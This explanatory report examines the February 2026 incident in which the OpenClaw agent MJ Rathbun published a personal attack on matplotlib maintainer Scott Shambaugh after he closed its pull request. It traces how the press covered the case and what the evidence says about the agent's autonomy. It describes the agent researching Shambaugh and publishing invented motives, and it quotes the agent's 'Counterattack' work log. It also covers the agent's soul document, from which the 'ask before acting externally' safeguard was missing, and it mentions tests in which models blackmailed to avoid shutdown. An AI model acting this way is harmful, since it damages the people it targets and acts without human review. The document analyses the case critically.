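# Stuart Russell and the press on the MJ Rathbun hit piece, February–March 2026

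## The rejected code, the blog post and the apology

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run a widely used piece of free software, after he rejected code it had submitted. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions, such as browsing the web, writing code and publishing a page. Shambaugh called the post a "hit piece", a published attack meant to damage someone's reputation. Newspapers and technology sites described the episode as bullying, revenge, blackmail or a sign of runaway autonomy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited it at a summit in India organised by the broadcaster NDTV as evidence that humans are losing control of AI.

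Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from Shambaugh's blog and from what the agent posted on its own website and on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, and the agent's account of itself is machine-written, so it matters which source each fact comes from.

### Matplotlib, OpenClaw and Moltbook

Matplotlib is a library of ready-made code for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Shambaugh (2026) put its downloads at about 130 million a month in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title. The project is open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and propose changes. A maintainer, often a volunteer like Shambaugh, reads each proposed change, called a pull request, and either merges it into the project or closes it. Shambaugh wrote that coding agents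 had brought a surge of poor submissions, and that the project now required a human in the loop for any new code who could show that they understood the change.

The project's published rules had been looser than that. Before the incident, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* for release 3.10.5 told people who used generative AI to make sure that they "fully understand the proposed changes" and could explain why those were correct. It did not mention agents acting by themselves. It recommended "good first issues", small and well-documented tasks, to new contributors, without saying that those contributors had to be human. Matplotlib may have tightened the text between that release and February. A later edition of the guide forbids bots and agents from opening pull requests or posting comments, warns that AI-generated pull requests on good first issues "will be closed", and asks every contributor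 to disclose any use of AI.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a personal assistant for calendars, email and reminders. It was previously named WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and became popular in late January 2026 after a post on the news forum Hacker News. (Shambaugh dated its release to two weeks before the incident, which is closer to when it became popular.) United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* attributed OpenClaw's novelty to wider access rather than smarter models. Earlier agent frameworks required users to write code, while anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could instruct OpenClaw, which then kept working on standing orders without further requests.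 A plain-text file called the "soul document", or SOUL.md, sets each OpenClaw agent's personality and rules, and the agent can edit it.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had opened at about the time OpenClaw became popular. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the technology site 404 Media warned against taking Moltbook's contents at face value, recalling that it had found a great deal of "clearly human activity" there posing as the work of AI.

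The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. On its profile, it offered to look through public scientific and engineering projects for small bugs and tasks, especially in computational physics and chemistry. The account held copies of several such projects. On its website, in *About MJ Rathbun*, the agent also mentioned the aim of earning cryptocurrency to pay for further development and computing access. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog traced the name to Mary Jane Rathbun (1860–1943), an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans; OpenClaw's emblem is a lobster.

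### Pull request 31132

The agent picked issue 31130 on Matplotlib's list, which Shambaugh had written up himself. In his second post, Shambaugh explained that he had found the possible speed-up, described the solution and run the benchmarks, which took him longer than making the change would have. He deliberately left the change undone, and the issue was labelled "Good first issue". The maintainers use such issues to give new programmers a small but real task, with help along the way.

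The change affected how the library joins lists of numbers, such as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the points on a line. The existing code called a function, column_stack, that writes one number from each list into memory in turn. The replacement, vstack, copies each list in one unbroken run, which is faster. A second instruction then makes the computer read the result as columns instead of rows, without moving any data. The swap is safe only where the lists have matching dimensions, and the agent reported finding three such places, in the files that handle lines, paths and patches (filled shapes).

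Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's second post about the affair, reports that the change cut the time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, a "36% speedup". The figure is correct as a reduction in time, since the saving of 7.45 microseconds is 36.1% of the original. Measured as speed, the gain is about 57%. According to Shambaugh, the maintainers decided in later discussion that the improvement was "too fragile / machine-specific" to be worth the effort, and that they would not have merged the code anyway.

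That verdict came after Shambaugh had closed the pull request. He closed it because, in the words the agent quoted back, "this issue is intended for human contributors", and he had learned from the agent's website that it was an AI. A commenter on his blog objected that a human beginner would also have resented working on a change that was never going to be accepted, and that rejecting it on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. The objection has some merit, although the maintainers seem to have reached their technical view only later. Another commenter replied that a human would at least have learned something, which was the point of the issue.

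Reports differ by a day on when the pull request was closed. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) puts it on a Tuesday, which would be 10 February. Mossdorf's *WTF*, an article for the German site heise, puts it on the Wednesday. According to the agent's log, dated 11 February, everything from the submission to the "public battle" took two hours. Shambaugh later worked out from GitHub data that the agent published the hit piece eight hours into a stretch of activity that began on Tuesday evening. Most likely, the pull request was closed in the night between the two days and the date depends on the time zone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, an entry in a public register of harms involving AI, dates the attack itself to 11 February.

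### The hit piece

The post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. The agent published it on its own website, then linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the comment, which ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

The blog post's main factual charge was hypocrisy. The agent had searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, found at least seven of his performance improvements that Matplotlib had merged, and compared one that gained 25% with its own 36% improvement. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two percentages describe different pieces of code, so the larger one isn't necessarily more valuable. Shambaugh's stated reason for closing the pull request was about who the issue was meant for, so his own performance work is irrelevant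 to it.

The post then claimed that seeing an AI do such work had "threatened" Shambaugh, imagined him asking himself "what's my value?", and concluded that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". "It's insecurity, plain and simple," it added. It also accused him of hiding other bots' comments. It presented the whole episode as discrimination, and Shambaugh as one of the "gatekeepers" who decide "based on prejudice" who may contribute.

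Shambaugh wrote that the agent also searched the internet beyond GitHub for personal information about him and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this". By his account, the post left out context and "presented hallucinated details as truth". A language model hallucinates when it produces false statements as if they were facts. In a later post, Shambaugh cited "obvious factual hallucinations" as one sign that a machine had written the post about him.

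The post invented Shambaugh's motive, as any reader can check. Nothing in the GitHub exchange, as either side reported it, shows that he feared for his position, and the post introduced the passage about that fear only as what its author thought had "actually happened". Other parts of the complaint were accurate. Shambaugh did close the pull request because an AI agent had submitted it, and he did so without a technical review. This mixture may help explain why the post persuaded people. Shambaugh's impression, not based on a count, was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog.

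NDTV's *AI Bot Tries to Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reported that Shambaugh responded publicly, calling the criticism inappropriate, reminding contributors of every kind that open-source communities have codes of conduct, and saying that personal attacks over a closed pull request would normally lead to a ban.

### The second post and the apology

*Two Hours of War* was posted on the agent's site with the same date as the attack. It reads like a work log, with headings for what the agent did, what it learned, what got in its way and what it would do next. The section on the hit piece is headed "Counterattack". The log reproduces the commands the agent used to look up Shambaugh's profile and contributions, labelled "Research the target", followed by the commands that published the post and the one that placed the comment. The lessons include "Research is weaponizable"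 and "Fight back". The plans are to watch whether Shambaugh responds or "doubles down", to consider an appeal to Matplotlib's other maintainers, and to document further incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights".

The log is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a fluent explanation of its earlier output without giving the actual cause. It is better evidence of what happened and in what order, because others could see the comment and the post it describes.

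The agent's apology came within about a day of the attack, since Willison mentioned it on 12 February. NDTV reported that in it the agent acknowledged having "crossed a line" and promised to respect the project's norms from then on. According to Shambaugh's data, the pull request, the hit piece and the apology all fell within a 59-hour period, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, when the account was active at regular intervals day and night. Even after the apology, Willison described the agent as "still running riot" across a set of open-source projects and blogging as it went.

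### Did the agent take the post down?

NDTV reported that the post "was later removed", and The Register called it a "now-removed blog post". *AI Agent Shames Developer After Matplotlib PR Rejection*, by the pseudonymous blogger fr0stb1rd, also said it was deleted "due to reactions", and gave the identifier of a saved version on GitHub that still contained the text. But Shambaugh, in his fourth post, listed "the hit piece not coming down after the apology" as a sign that no person was supervising the agent.

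Shambaugh is the more reliable source on this point. He had good reason to check it, wrote about a week after the event, and drew an inference from it. NDTV relied at least partly on another outlet's report. None of the three accounts of a removal gives a time for it. *Two Hours of War*, which stayed on the agent's site, still has the address of the hit piece at the bottom.

The confusion may have come from events recorded in the same log. The agent's first comment on the pull request gave the wrong address for the post, so the agent deleted the comment and tried again. It had also saved the post in two folders of its site. Anyone who followed the first link, or saw one copy disappear, could have concluded that the post was gone. This is a guess, and the reports would also fit if the post was briefly removed and then restored. The evidence does not support the story that the agent apologised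 and withdrew the attack.

### The following week

Shambaugh published his first post on 12 February, in the middle of the agent's 59-hour run, and his second on 13 February. By then reporters had taken up the story, and the technology site Ars Technica had printed quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he never wrote. His third post, which analysed the agent's activity, probably dates from 16 or 17 February, because in it he wrote that the attack had happened "last week" and that the operator, the person who set up and ran MJ Rathbun, was still unknown. The agent was still offering code to other projects at that time.

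The operator then came forward anonymously in a statement on the agent's blog. In *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, bb88 quoted its opening words, "First, I'm a human typing this post." Shambaugh counted six days between the hit piece and the statement, which dates the statement to about 17 February. In it, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

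Shambaugh discussed that statement in his fourth post. It was online by the early hours of 20 February, Universal Time, when he last revised his first post, which links to it. He had asked the operator to shut the agent down, and he reported that its GitHub account had stopped being active the day before he wrote, so by 19 February at the latest. The agent's blog had meanwhile gained a post describing its configuration, "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out". Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff not to delete the account, to preserve a public record. The profile page stayed up, with the agent's copies of other people's projects marked as archives.

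## Who reported the story, when, and from what sources

Reporters frame an event by choosing words and context that show readers what kind of event it is. Several frames fit the facts about MJ Rathbun. Writing that the agent "published" a critical post describes only the act. "Shamed" adds an aim, "retaliated" adds a motive, and "went rogue" implies that someone had the agent under control until then. Context matters as much as the verb. The incident looks like a security threat when it is reported alongside laboratory tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail, and like one more burden on volunteers when it is reported alongside complaints about poor code submissions.

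Shambaugh framed the event before any journalist did. The summary at the top of his first post calls it a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild", where "misaligned" means that a system acts against what people want from it. Further down he called it, in computer security jargon, an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", then explained in plain language that an AI had tried to "bully its way into your software". He wrote of anger, shaming, bullying and blackmail in that post, and reporters took much of their vocabulary from it.

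### The first days

Shambaugh published the post at 16:22 UTC on Thursday 12 February, about a day after the hit piece. He later said he had spent hours drafting it on the day the hit piece appeared, to establish "a strong counter-narrative" before people accepted the agent's version.

The story reached a large audience through Hacker News. Shambaugh noted that within an hour or two of it becoming popular there, somebody had created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN. He suspected that outsiders hoping for a quick profit were behind it. Willison linked to the post on the same day and quoted the passage about bullying.

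The Register also reported the story on 12 February and wrote in its headline that the bot had "seemingly" shamed the developer. Fast Company likewise described the post as retaliatory public shaming, perhaps the first case of its kind.

*An AI agent got its code rejected*, published by the German technology site The Decoder, presented the agent's autonomy with more certainty than Shambaugh did when he discussed the question directly. It opened by describing the agent as acting "independently" and attributed to Shambaugh the statement that this was "a fully autonomous agent". The summary of Shambaugh's post used the word "autonomously", but in his direct discussion he wrote only that "more than likely" no human had told the AI to do it. The Decoder included that caution in a later paragraph, which said the behaviour "likely wasn't directly commanded by a human". A few days later, The Decoder's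 *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* was more cautious near the start, saying the agent "allegedly" wrote the hit piece.

TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the Ars Technica story to 13 February. The site soon retracted it because it contained invented quotations. The retraction became news too, which drew more attention to the original story. Shambaugh counted more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement within about a day.

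### Before the operator came forward

The Wall Street Journal published its article by 15 February, when Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) criticised it. The Journal used "bullying" in its headline but called the bot "apparently autonomous" in its opening, which the blog MishTalk reproduced in *AI Bot Gets Mad at Human for Rejecting its Code*. MishTalk added in its own summary that the bot was "infuriated".

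At heise, Mossdorf was more guarded. An OpenClaw bot had "apparently" published a negative blog post, and Shambaugh's rejection had "apparently" offended the "feelings" of the "stochastic parrot". The last phrase is a sceptic's name for a language model, a machine that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The quotation marks around "feelings" let Mossdorf tell the story as a quarrel while reminding readers that one party probably had nothing to be offended with. He worked from Shambaugh's exchange with the agent on GitHub, the agent's own posts and Shambaugh's second post. He quoted the complaint about the two speed-ups and a line calling Shambaugh "obsessed with performance", then said that the attacks became more personal and that he would spare readers the rest. (His quotations have been through German and back. In heise's English edition the agent asks people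 to judge the code, "not the programmer", where it had written "coder".)

Mossdorf also quoted the agent's apology and reported that the hit piece was "still accessible", which supports Shambaugh's account that it stayed up. Other outlets were wrong or out of date on this point. Mossdorf closed with his opinion that a machine simulating a sentient person may pass for a harmless fad, but open-source volunteers have enough to do without personal attacks, "statistically fabricated or not".

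PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* is by a self-described "loud and proud AI sceptic". She wrote that the bot retaliated with an "angry" blog post, putting quotation marks around "angry" but not "retaliated". Much of the article consists of Shambaugh's questions about what could come next, including whether a future employer's chatbot would find the post and side with "a fellow AI", and how many people would pay $10,000 to keep an affair secret. PC Gamer added that Shambaugh had found social media pages tied to the agent, including a Moltbook account, and that nobody had yet claimed it.

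The writer feared that someone could "set and forget" an agent to publish character assassinations across the web. That is a reasonable worry about the technology, but it involves a person who wants the attacks, and when the article appeared, it was still unknown whether anyone had wanted this one.

Two other outlets were openly doubtful. 404 Media wrote of an "alleged AI agent", and Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* disputed the Journal's headline. NDTV ran a short item, plainer than most, about a bot that tried to "publicly shame" a developer.

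### After the operator came forward

The operator's statement of about 17 February gave reporters a second firsthand source, though the operator was anonymous and had an interest in the outcome. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, posted on 21 February, reported that the operator had come forward and had deleted the virtual machine, the simulated computer on which the agent ran. According to its GitHub profile, the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely". Spiers interviewed Shambaugh and quoted the operator in a column she wrote for the New York Times that month, which she reproduced in *Revenge of the Angry Bot*.

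The first version of the story kept circulating elsewhere. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted Shambaugh's original summary in *Malicious AI* on 19 February, with the one-word comment "Interesting" and links to Shambaugh's second post and the Journal. The summary still described the agent as "of unknown ownership". The first reader to comment objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

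By March, stories on other subjects were using the incident as an example. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), a 10 March report on maintainers swamped by machine-made submissions, mentioned it briefly. Axios reported that the agent "allegedly wrote a disparaging blog post" and cited this as evidence that some agents do not "take rejection well". James Ranson, who maintains a project called Trickster, told Axios that he and his colleagues were "just praying" not to become the next target of such submissions.

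Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* presented the agent itself as the danger. The headline includes the terms "rogue" and "disgruntled bot", and the line beneath it refers to "another OpenClaw AI agent going rogue". The writer, Ben Stockton, grouped the incident with Anthropic's tests, in which models tried to avoid shutdown through blackmail, and a widely shared story about OpenClaw wiping the inbox of an AI executive at Meta. He took the facts from Shambaugh's first post and credited The Decoder with leading him to it. He described the agent's apology as bizarre and predicted "further rogue actions like this".

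The word "rogue" makes these three cases sound more alike than they are. In Anthropic's tests, researchers built the situation to see what the models would do, and the inbox story is about lost data. Whether the word fits Rathbun depends on what the agent was supposed to do. The best evidence on that is the operator's account of its instructions, but Stockton did not mention the operator.

Stockton's article probably appeared about 21 March, a month after the statement, though the evidence for the exact day is thin. *Autonomous AI Agent Publishes Reputational Attack After Code Rejection* (2026), a short online summary, bears that date and credits its picture to Tom's Hardware. A reader commenting beneath Stockton's article called the news "a few weeks old" and mentioned the dismissal of the Ars Technica reporter. The same reader replied "Not fake, simply late" to another who had accused the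 site of publishing fake news, apparently because they took the Ars retraction to mean that the whole story was false.

The online summary goes further than Stockton. It presents the incident, a single attack on one man, as proof that agents can "conduct reputational attacks at scale".

### The coverage in order

The table lists the main reports by date, as closely as the articles allow. The fourth column names the people each reporter contacted or, if there were none, the material the report is based on.

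| Date (2026) | Outlet | Kind | Contacts and sources | Main words for the act | Operator's statement public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | The Register | News | — | "seemingly shames" | No |
| 12–17 February | The Decoder | News | Shambaugh's blog | "hit piece", written "independently" | No |
| 13 February | Ars Technica | News, retracted | Shambaugh's blog; did not contact him | "published a hit piece" | No |
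| By 15 February | Wall Street Journal | News | Tried to identify the agent's creator | "bullying", "aggression" | No |
| 15 February | 404 Media | News | Wrote to Shambaugh and to the agent's apparent address; no reply | "hit piece", attributed to Shambaugh | No |
| 13–18 February | Mossdorf, heise | News with comment | GitHub, the agent's blog, Shambaugh's blog | "apparently" published a negative post | Probably not |
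| 15–17 February | PC Gamer | News with comment | Shambaugh's blog | "retaliate" | No |
| About 17 February | Gizmodo | Commentary | The agent's earlier posts, Shambaugh's blog, the Journal | "feeble attempt at sliming" | Not mentioned |
| After the apology | NDTV | News | MEXC and the agent's own account | "publicly shame" | Not mentioned |
| 21 February | Slashdot | News digest | Shambaugh's blog, the agent's GitHub profile | "attacking" | Yes, and reported |
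| Late February | Spiers, New York Times | Column | Interviewed Shambaugh | "bratty wrath" | Yes, and quoted |
| 10 March | Axios | News | Spoke to another maintainer | "allegedly wrote a disparaging blog post" | Yes |
| About 21 March | Tom's Hardware | News | Shambaugh's blog, found through The Decoder | "rogue", "disgruntled" | Yes, but not mentioned |

### How much rested on one blog

Most of these reports trace back to Shambaugh, and several to him alone. The Decoder, PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware quoted no one who had looked at the affair independently. NDTV instead named as its sources MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, and "a report by MJ Rathbun", so part of its account came from the agent whose conduct was in question.

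Relying on Shambaugh did little harm to coverage of the basic facts, because his post linked to the pull request and the agent's articles, which any reader could open. It mattered more when reporters addressed whether a person had been involved, because this could not be determined from the public pages and Shambaugh was inferring. In a 9 March interview with the editor of an actuaries' magazine, published as a transcript in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), he said he had not been certain at the start even that he was dealing with an agent.

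Reporters who looked beyond the blog tended to write more cautiously. The Journal searched for the agent's creator without success, according to Gizmodo, and wrote "apparently autonomous". Mossdorf read the GitHub thread and wrote "apparently". 404 Media tried an email address that seemed to belong to the agent's account, got no reply, and did not treat the agent's autonomy as established. Gizmodo read the agent's earlier posts and suspected a careless human. Spiers was an exception, with both an interview and the operator's statement, and still called Rathbun "by all indications, an autonomous chatbot". But by then the evidence of autonomy was better than in the first week.

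Shambaugh was an unusually careful source for a person writing about an attack on himself. He published the agent's activity data, set out rival explanations and put odds on them. He was also trying to persuade people. He told Weiss that the post "didn't bother me personally" and that he had "been pushing the story" because he was concerned about wider effects. On his blog he had called the hit piece "defamatory", but in the same interview he said he did not feel that it was libellous, since the untrue parts were "not materially defaming". By then the stronger word had circulated for weeks, and reporters who had copied it could not have known that he would qualify it.

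### The quarter who sided with the agent

In his second post, on 13 February, Shambaugh judged that the hit piece had "been effective", based on the comments, about a quarter of which seemed to him to favour the agent. He wrote that the piece was well made and emotionally compelling, and that checking every claim one reads is an impossible amount of work, so he didn't think these commenters were foolish. He cited the "bullshit asymmetry principle", which holds that refuting a false claim takes far more effort than making one. Public figures had long faced that imbalance, and he thought that easily produced machine-written attacks would now extend it to everyone else.

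His explanation fits where that support clustered, since readers who followed a link straight to the agent's blog read the accusation before the reply. But the people who linked to the blog, and their readers, may already have been friendlier to AI contributors. Some commenters also objected to closing a pull request because of who had sent it, and would have done so without the hit piece.

The figure is very rough. Shambaugh named no sites, gave no number of comments and did not say how he had sorted the ambiguous ones. He was counting comments rather than people, during the first day or two of an argument about himself. He also could not know how many of the comments came from machines. At least one commenter under his own post introduced itself as an OpenClaw agent called Ember, posting through its human. Ember called Shambaugh's impression "the 25% persuasion rate".

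## Autonomy: did a person tell the agent to write the post?

Reports that called MJ Rathbun "autonomous" could have meant any of four things: that a language model wrote the text, that nobody approved it before publication, that nobody ordered an attack, or that the agent had itself rewritten the rules it was following. Some of these can be true while others are false. For example, a person might order an attack and leave the wording to a model, or order nothing but approve the finished draft.

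Different claims about the agent's autonomy need different evidence. The style and speed of the writing can show that a model produced the post. Showing that nobody approved it would require the agent's session log, which records the messages it received and the commands it issued, for the minutes before publication. Showing that nobody ordered it would require every instruction in force that night, including the operator's messages, the configuration files and the scheduled tasks. Only dated versions of the soul document, together with the log, could settle whether the agent had changed its own rules.

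The public has the writing, the account's activity on GitHub, a soul document without its history, and an anonymous operator's statements. Nobody has published full logs, and they may no longer exist, because the operator deleted the machine on which the agent ran. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so any one company's records would be incomplete.

### The activity data and the writing

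Robert Lehmann, who answered Shambaugh's call for forensic help, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account had been active for 59 hours without a break, and the attack came eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

The account was active for longer than a person working by hand could have gone without sleep, which is good evidence that software was running it. This doesn't show whether somebody sent the agent a message in the eighth hour. The operator later said that the agent had set up scheduled tasks for almost everything it did, and such tasks keep running whether or not a person also steps in. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day. Much of it was replies to other people, so he concluded that the pattern probably reflected the habits of American users more than the bot's.

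The speed and style of the posts strongly suggest that a model wrote them. Shambaugh noted that posts of about 1,000 words appeared back to back, faster than a person could have researched and written them. They were full of dashes, bold type, headings and short lead-in questions, and they gave every point the same weight. The operator's statement, by contrast, rambles and contains spelling mistakes. It also has curly apostrophes where the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggested to Shambaugh that a person had composed it in a word processor and pasted it in.

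The work log that Rathbun posted after the attack includes mundane details, such as the agent having to give the full location of GitHub's tool on the disk because the short command failed. Agents often run into this kind of obstacle, and a hoaxer would have had to think of inventing it.

A model almost certainly wrote the post, and an agent probably published it, but a person could have got the same prose at the same speed by typing one angry sentence to the agent. Évelyne, a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, suspected this. She thought the hit piece broke too sharply with the tone of the agent's earlier posts, and suggested that the operator had been playing a character through the agent and had taken the rejection personally. The change of tone is weak evidence, though, because a model may well write differently after a rejection than when it reports a bug fix.

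404 Media took the most sceptical position of any news outlet. It wrote that, from the information then online, there was "no way of knowing" whether Rathbun was an agent acting autonomously, whether it had actually written a hit piece, or whether it was a human pretending to be an AI. The site regarded AI agents in general as overhyped, and it was writing before Shambaugh's activity data and the operator's statement came out. That later evidence makes it much less likely that Rathbun was simply a human pretending to be an AI, but 404 Media's doubt still applies to whether a person told the agent to write the post. Willison wrote on 12 February that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw bot might do on its own, but that it was also "trivial" to prompt a bot into such things while keeping full control of it.

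Gizmodo found that one of the agent's earlier posts, titled "Today's Topic", was a template with blanks in square brackets, including a sentence that began "Today I learned about [topic]". Gizmodo inferred that somebody had told the agent to write excited first-person posts whether or not anything interesting had happened, and that one careless person was therefore responsible.

The first half of this turned out to be right. The operator had told the agent to build a website and blog frequently about its work, which was easier than getting messages from it. Gizmodo also described the agent as working under "tight constraints", which doesn't fit the operator's account well. The template has blanks for lessons and insights, and nothing in it calls for attacks. But an instruction to blog about everything helps explain why the agent complained in a public article instead of another GitHub comment.

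### What the operator admitted

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarised the statement that appeared on the agent's blog in mid-February. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe from it. Its job was to find and fix bugs in science-related projects and submit the fixes. It managed its own schedule for checking GitHub mentions, looking for new projects and answering comments.

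The operator claimed to have given the agent very little guidance. Most messages were a few words long, such as "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied telling the agent to go after Shambaugh's GitHub profile and denied reading the post before it went up. Shambaugh quoted a third, garbled denial as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, that is an admission, but the sentences on either side make sense only if a "not" has dropped out.

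When the agent passed on the angry reactions to its comment, the operator replied, "you should act more professional", and by this account said nothing more. In the statement, the operator apologized if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh. Shambaugh and The Decoder both pointed out that the operator had not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

The operator is anonymous, had an obvious interest in the outcome, and destroyed the machine that could have confirmed this account. But "you respond, dont ask me" is an unflattering thing to admit, and someone inventing an excuse could have invented a better one. Even so, admitting to carelessness is less damaging than admitting to malice, so the confession may still be a convenient one.

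Even if every word is true, the operator's statement leaves out what the operator and the agent told each other when Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request. The operator described replies such as "respond how you want" as usual. Suppose the agent reported the closure that night and got that reply. Nobody would have ordered an attack or read the post, but a person would have known about the dispute and let the agent choose its response minutes before it published the post.

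The agent had already backed up part of the account. In a GitHub comment, it said the advice not to waste effort arguing with maintainers came only after the Matplotlib affair. It also said in that comment that it had deployed itself. When Shambaugh first quoted the comment, he called it confused and advised against relying on it much. In his fourth post, however, he listed the agent's comments about the late guidance among his evidence for autonomy. His first judgment was sounder, because the comment is machine-written and the operator had access to the agent's accounts.

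### The soul document

The operator also published the agent's soul document, about a page of plain English that OpenClaw gives the model in the agent's normal sessions. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes a "jailbreak", an elaborate prompt designed to get around its safety training, and he saw no sign of one in the file.

Rathbun's SOUL.md differs a good deal from the default that comes with the software, a copy of which appears in skills421's *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw* (2026), a blog post first dated the day after the attack. Many of the differences can be traced to the "Molty prompt", a ready-made text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. The guide advises users to paste the prompt into the agent and let the agent rewrite its own file. Several of the bluntest lines in Rathbun's document match the prompt almost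 word for word.

| Subject | Default file, February 2026 | Rathbun's file | Probable origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "Your a scientific programming God!" | A person, judging by the spelling |
| Opinions | "You're allowed to disagree" | "Stop hedging with 'it depends.'" | Molty prompt |
| Candour | No rule | "Charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating." | Molty prompt |
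| Swearing | No rule | "Swear when it lands." | Molty prompt |
| Conflict | No rule | "Don't stand down." | Unknown |
| Free speech | No rule | "Champion Free Speech." | Probably a person |
| Public actions | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | No rule | Perhaps deleted because of the Molty prompt |
| Limits | "Remember you're a guest." | "Don't be an asshole." | Unknown |

The prompt was circulating by the day of the attack. On 11 February the Chinese technology blogger 蚁工厂 (2026) posted it on Weibo with a translation, describing it as the latest from OpenClaw's author. It may have come out earlier.

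This matters for the claim that the agent rewrote its own rules. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had suggested that an agent could start with harmless instructions, repeatedly edit its soul document, and drift into aggression. When he saw the real file, he took the lines that resembled AI writing as evidence of such drift. Most of those lines resemble the Molty prompt even more closely. The operator most likely pasted in a popular text, and the model rewrote it.

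The pronouns also suggest this. In the prompt, the user asks the agent to speak up "if I'm about to do something dumb". Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", which is how the line would read if the agent had put its user's request into its own voice. If so, the agent did edit its rules, but only by rewording what its user had asked for.

The default file contains warnings to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public", and to ask first when in doubt. Neither warning is in Rathbun's version. The Molty prompt includes an instruction to delete every rule that sounds corporate or could appear in an employee handbook, and "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" fits that description. The operator may have removed the agent's main safeguard against this kind of post without noticing, while trying to make the agent less boring. This is a guess, since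 nobody has the earlier versions.

OpenClaw cautions in the guide that "personality is not permission to be sloppy" and that an agent's tone should suit the place where it posts. It also recommends keeping operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md, so the agent may have had instructions beyond the soul document. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a later version of the default, has a firmer rule that the agent should check before "public or outbound actions nobody asked for". The old wording applied only when the agent was in doubt, so it may never apply to a model that writes this confidently.

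The line most relevant to the attack is "Don't stand down". It continues, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." Neither the default file nor the Molty prompt has anything like it. According to Shambaugh, the operator didn't know when this line or the one about free speech had appeared in the file or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

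The line is also the only passage in Shambaugh's copy of the document with curly apostrophes. He had already cited curly apostrophes to argue that the operator's statement came from a word processor. Here they suggest that someone pasted the line in from elsewhere, but this is weak evidence because models sometimes produce them too.

But the file also has what it calls "The Only Real Rule", which begins "Don't be an asshole" and ends "Everything else is fair game". The hit piece broke that rule by most people's standards. With both instructions in the file, the model has to decide whether a closed pull request counts as bullying and whether a personal attack counts as pushing back. The post treats the closure as discrimination, which would make the attack self-defence.

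In a subheading, The Decoder stated as fact that the personality file "drove the agent's aggression". Shambaugh likewise found it easy to see how an agent with such instructions would write such a post, but the link is easy to see only in hindsight. Many other people's agents presumably had the same lines about swearing and strong opinions, yet Shambaugh's case was the first of its kind. A proper test would give the same file and the same rejection to the same model many times and count the attacks. Neither Shambaugh nor The Decoder identified which of the operator's models wrote the post. The published file also dates from about six days after the attack and may have changed in between.

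### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh assigned probabilities to three hypotheses. He thought it 75% likely that the agent wrote the post autonomously, without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He thought it 20% likely that the operator directed the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, and 5% likely that a human posing as an AI wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it by hand.

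He distinguished two versions within the 75%. In one, the operator wrote a combative soul document and the attack was a predictable result, even if nobody intended it. In the other, the agent made the document combative through its own edits. He thought the truth lay somewhere between them and didn't give each version its own share of the 75%. The match with the Molty prompt favours the first version, although the operator may have copied much of the combative language instead of writing it.

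The case for autonomy rests mainly on the operator's denial, the agent's habit of working and blogging by itself, and a soul document consistent with the act. Some of Shambaugh's other points are weaker. He argued that a troll would not have let the agent apologise and then attack nobody else, but the operator had told the agent to be more professional, which may explain the apology. He also took the hit piece staying online as a sign that no operator was present. The operator has since admitted to receiving messages about the reaction, so indifference is a better explanation than absence.

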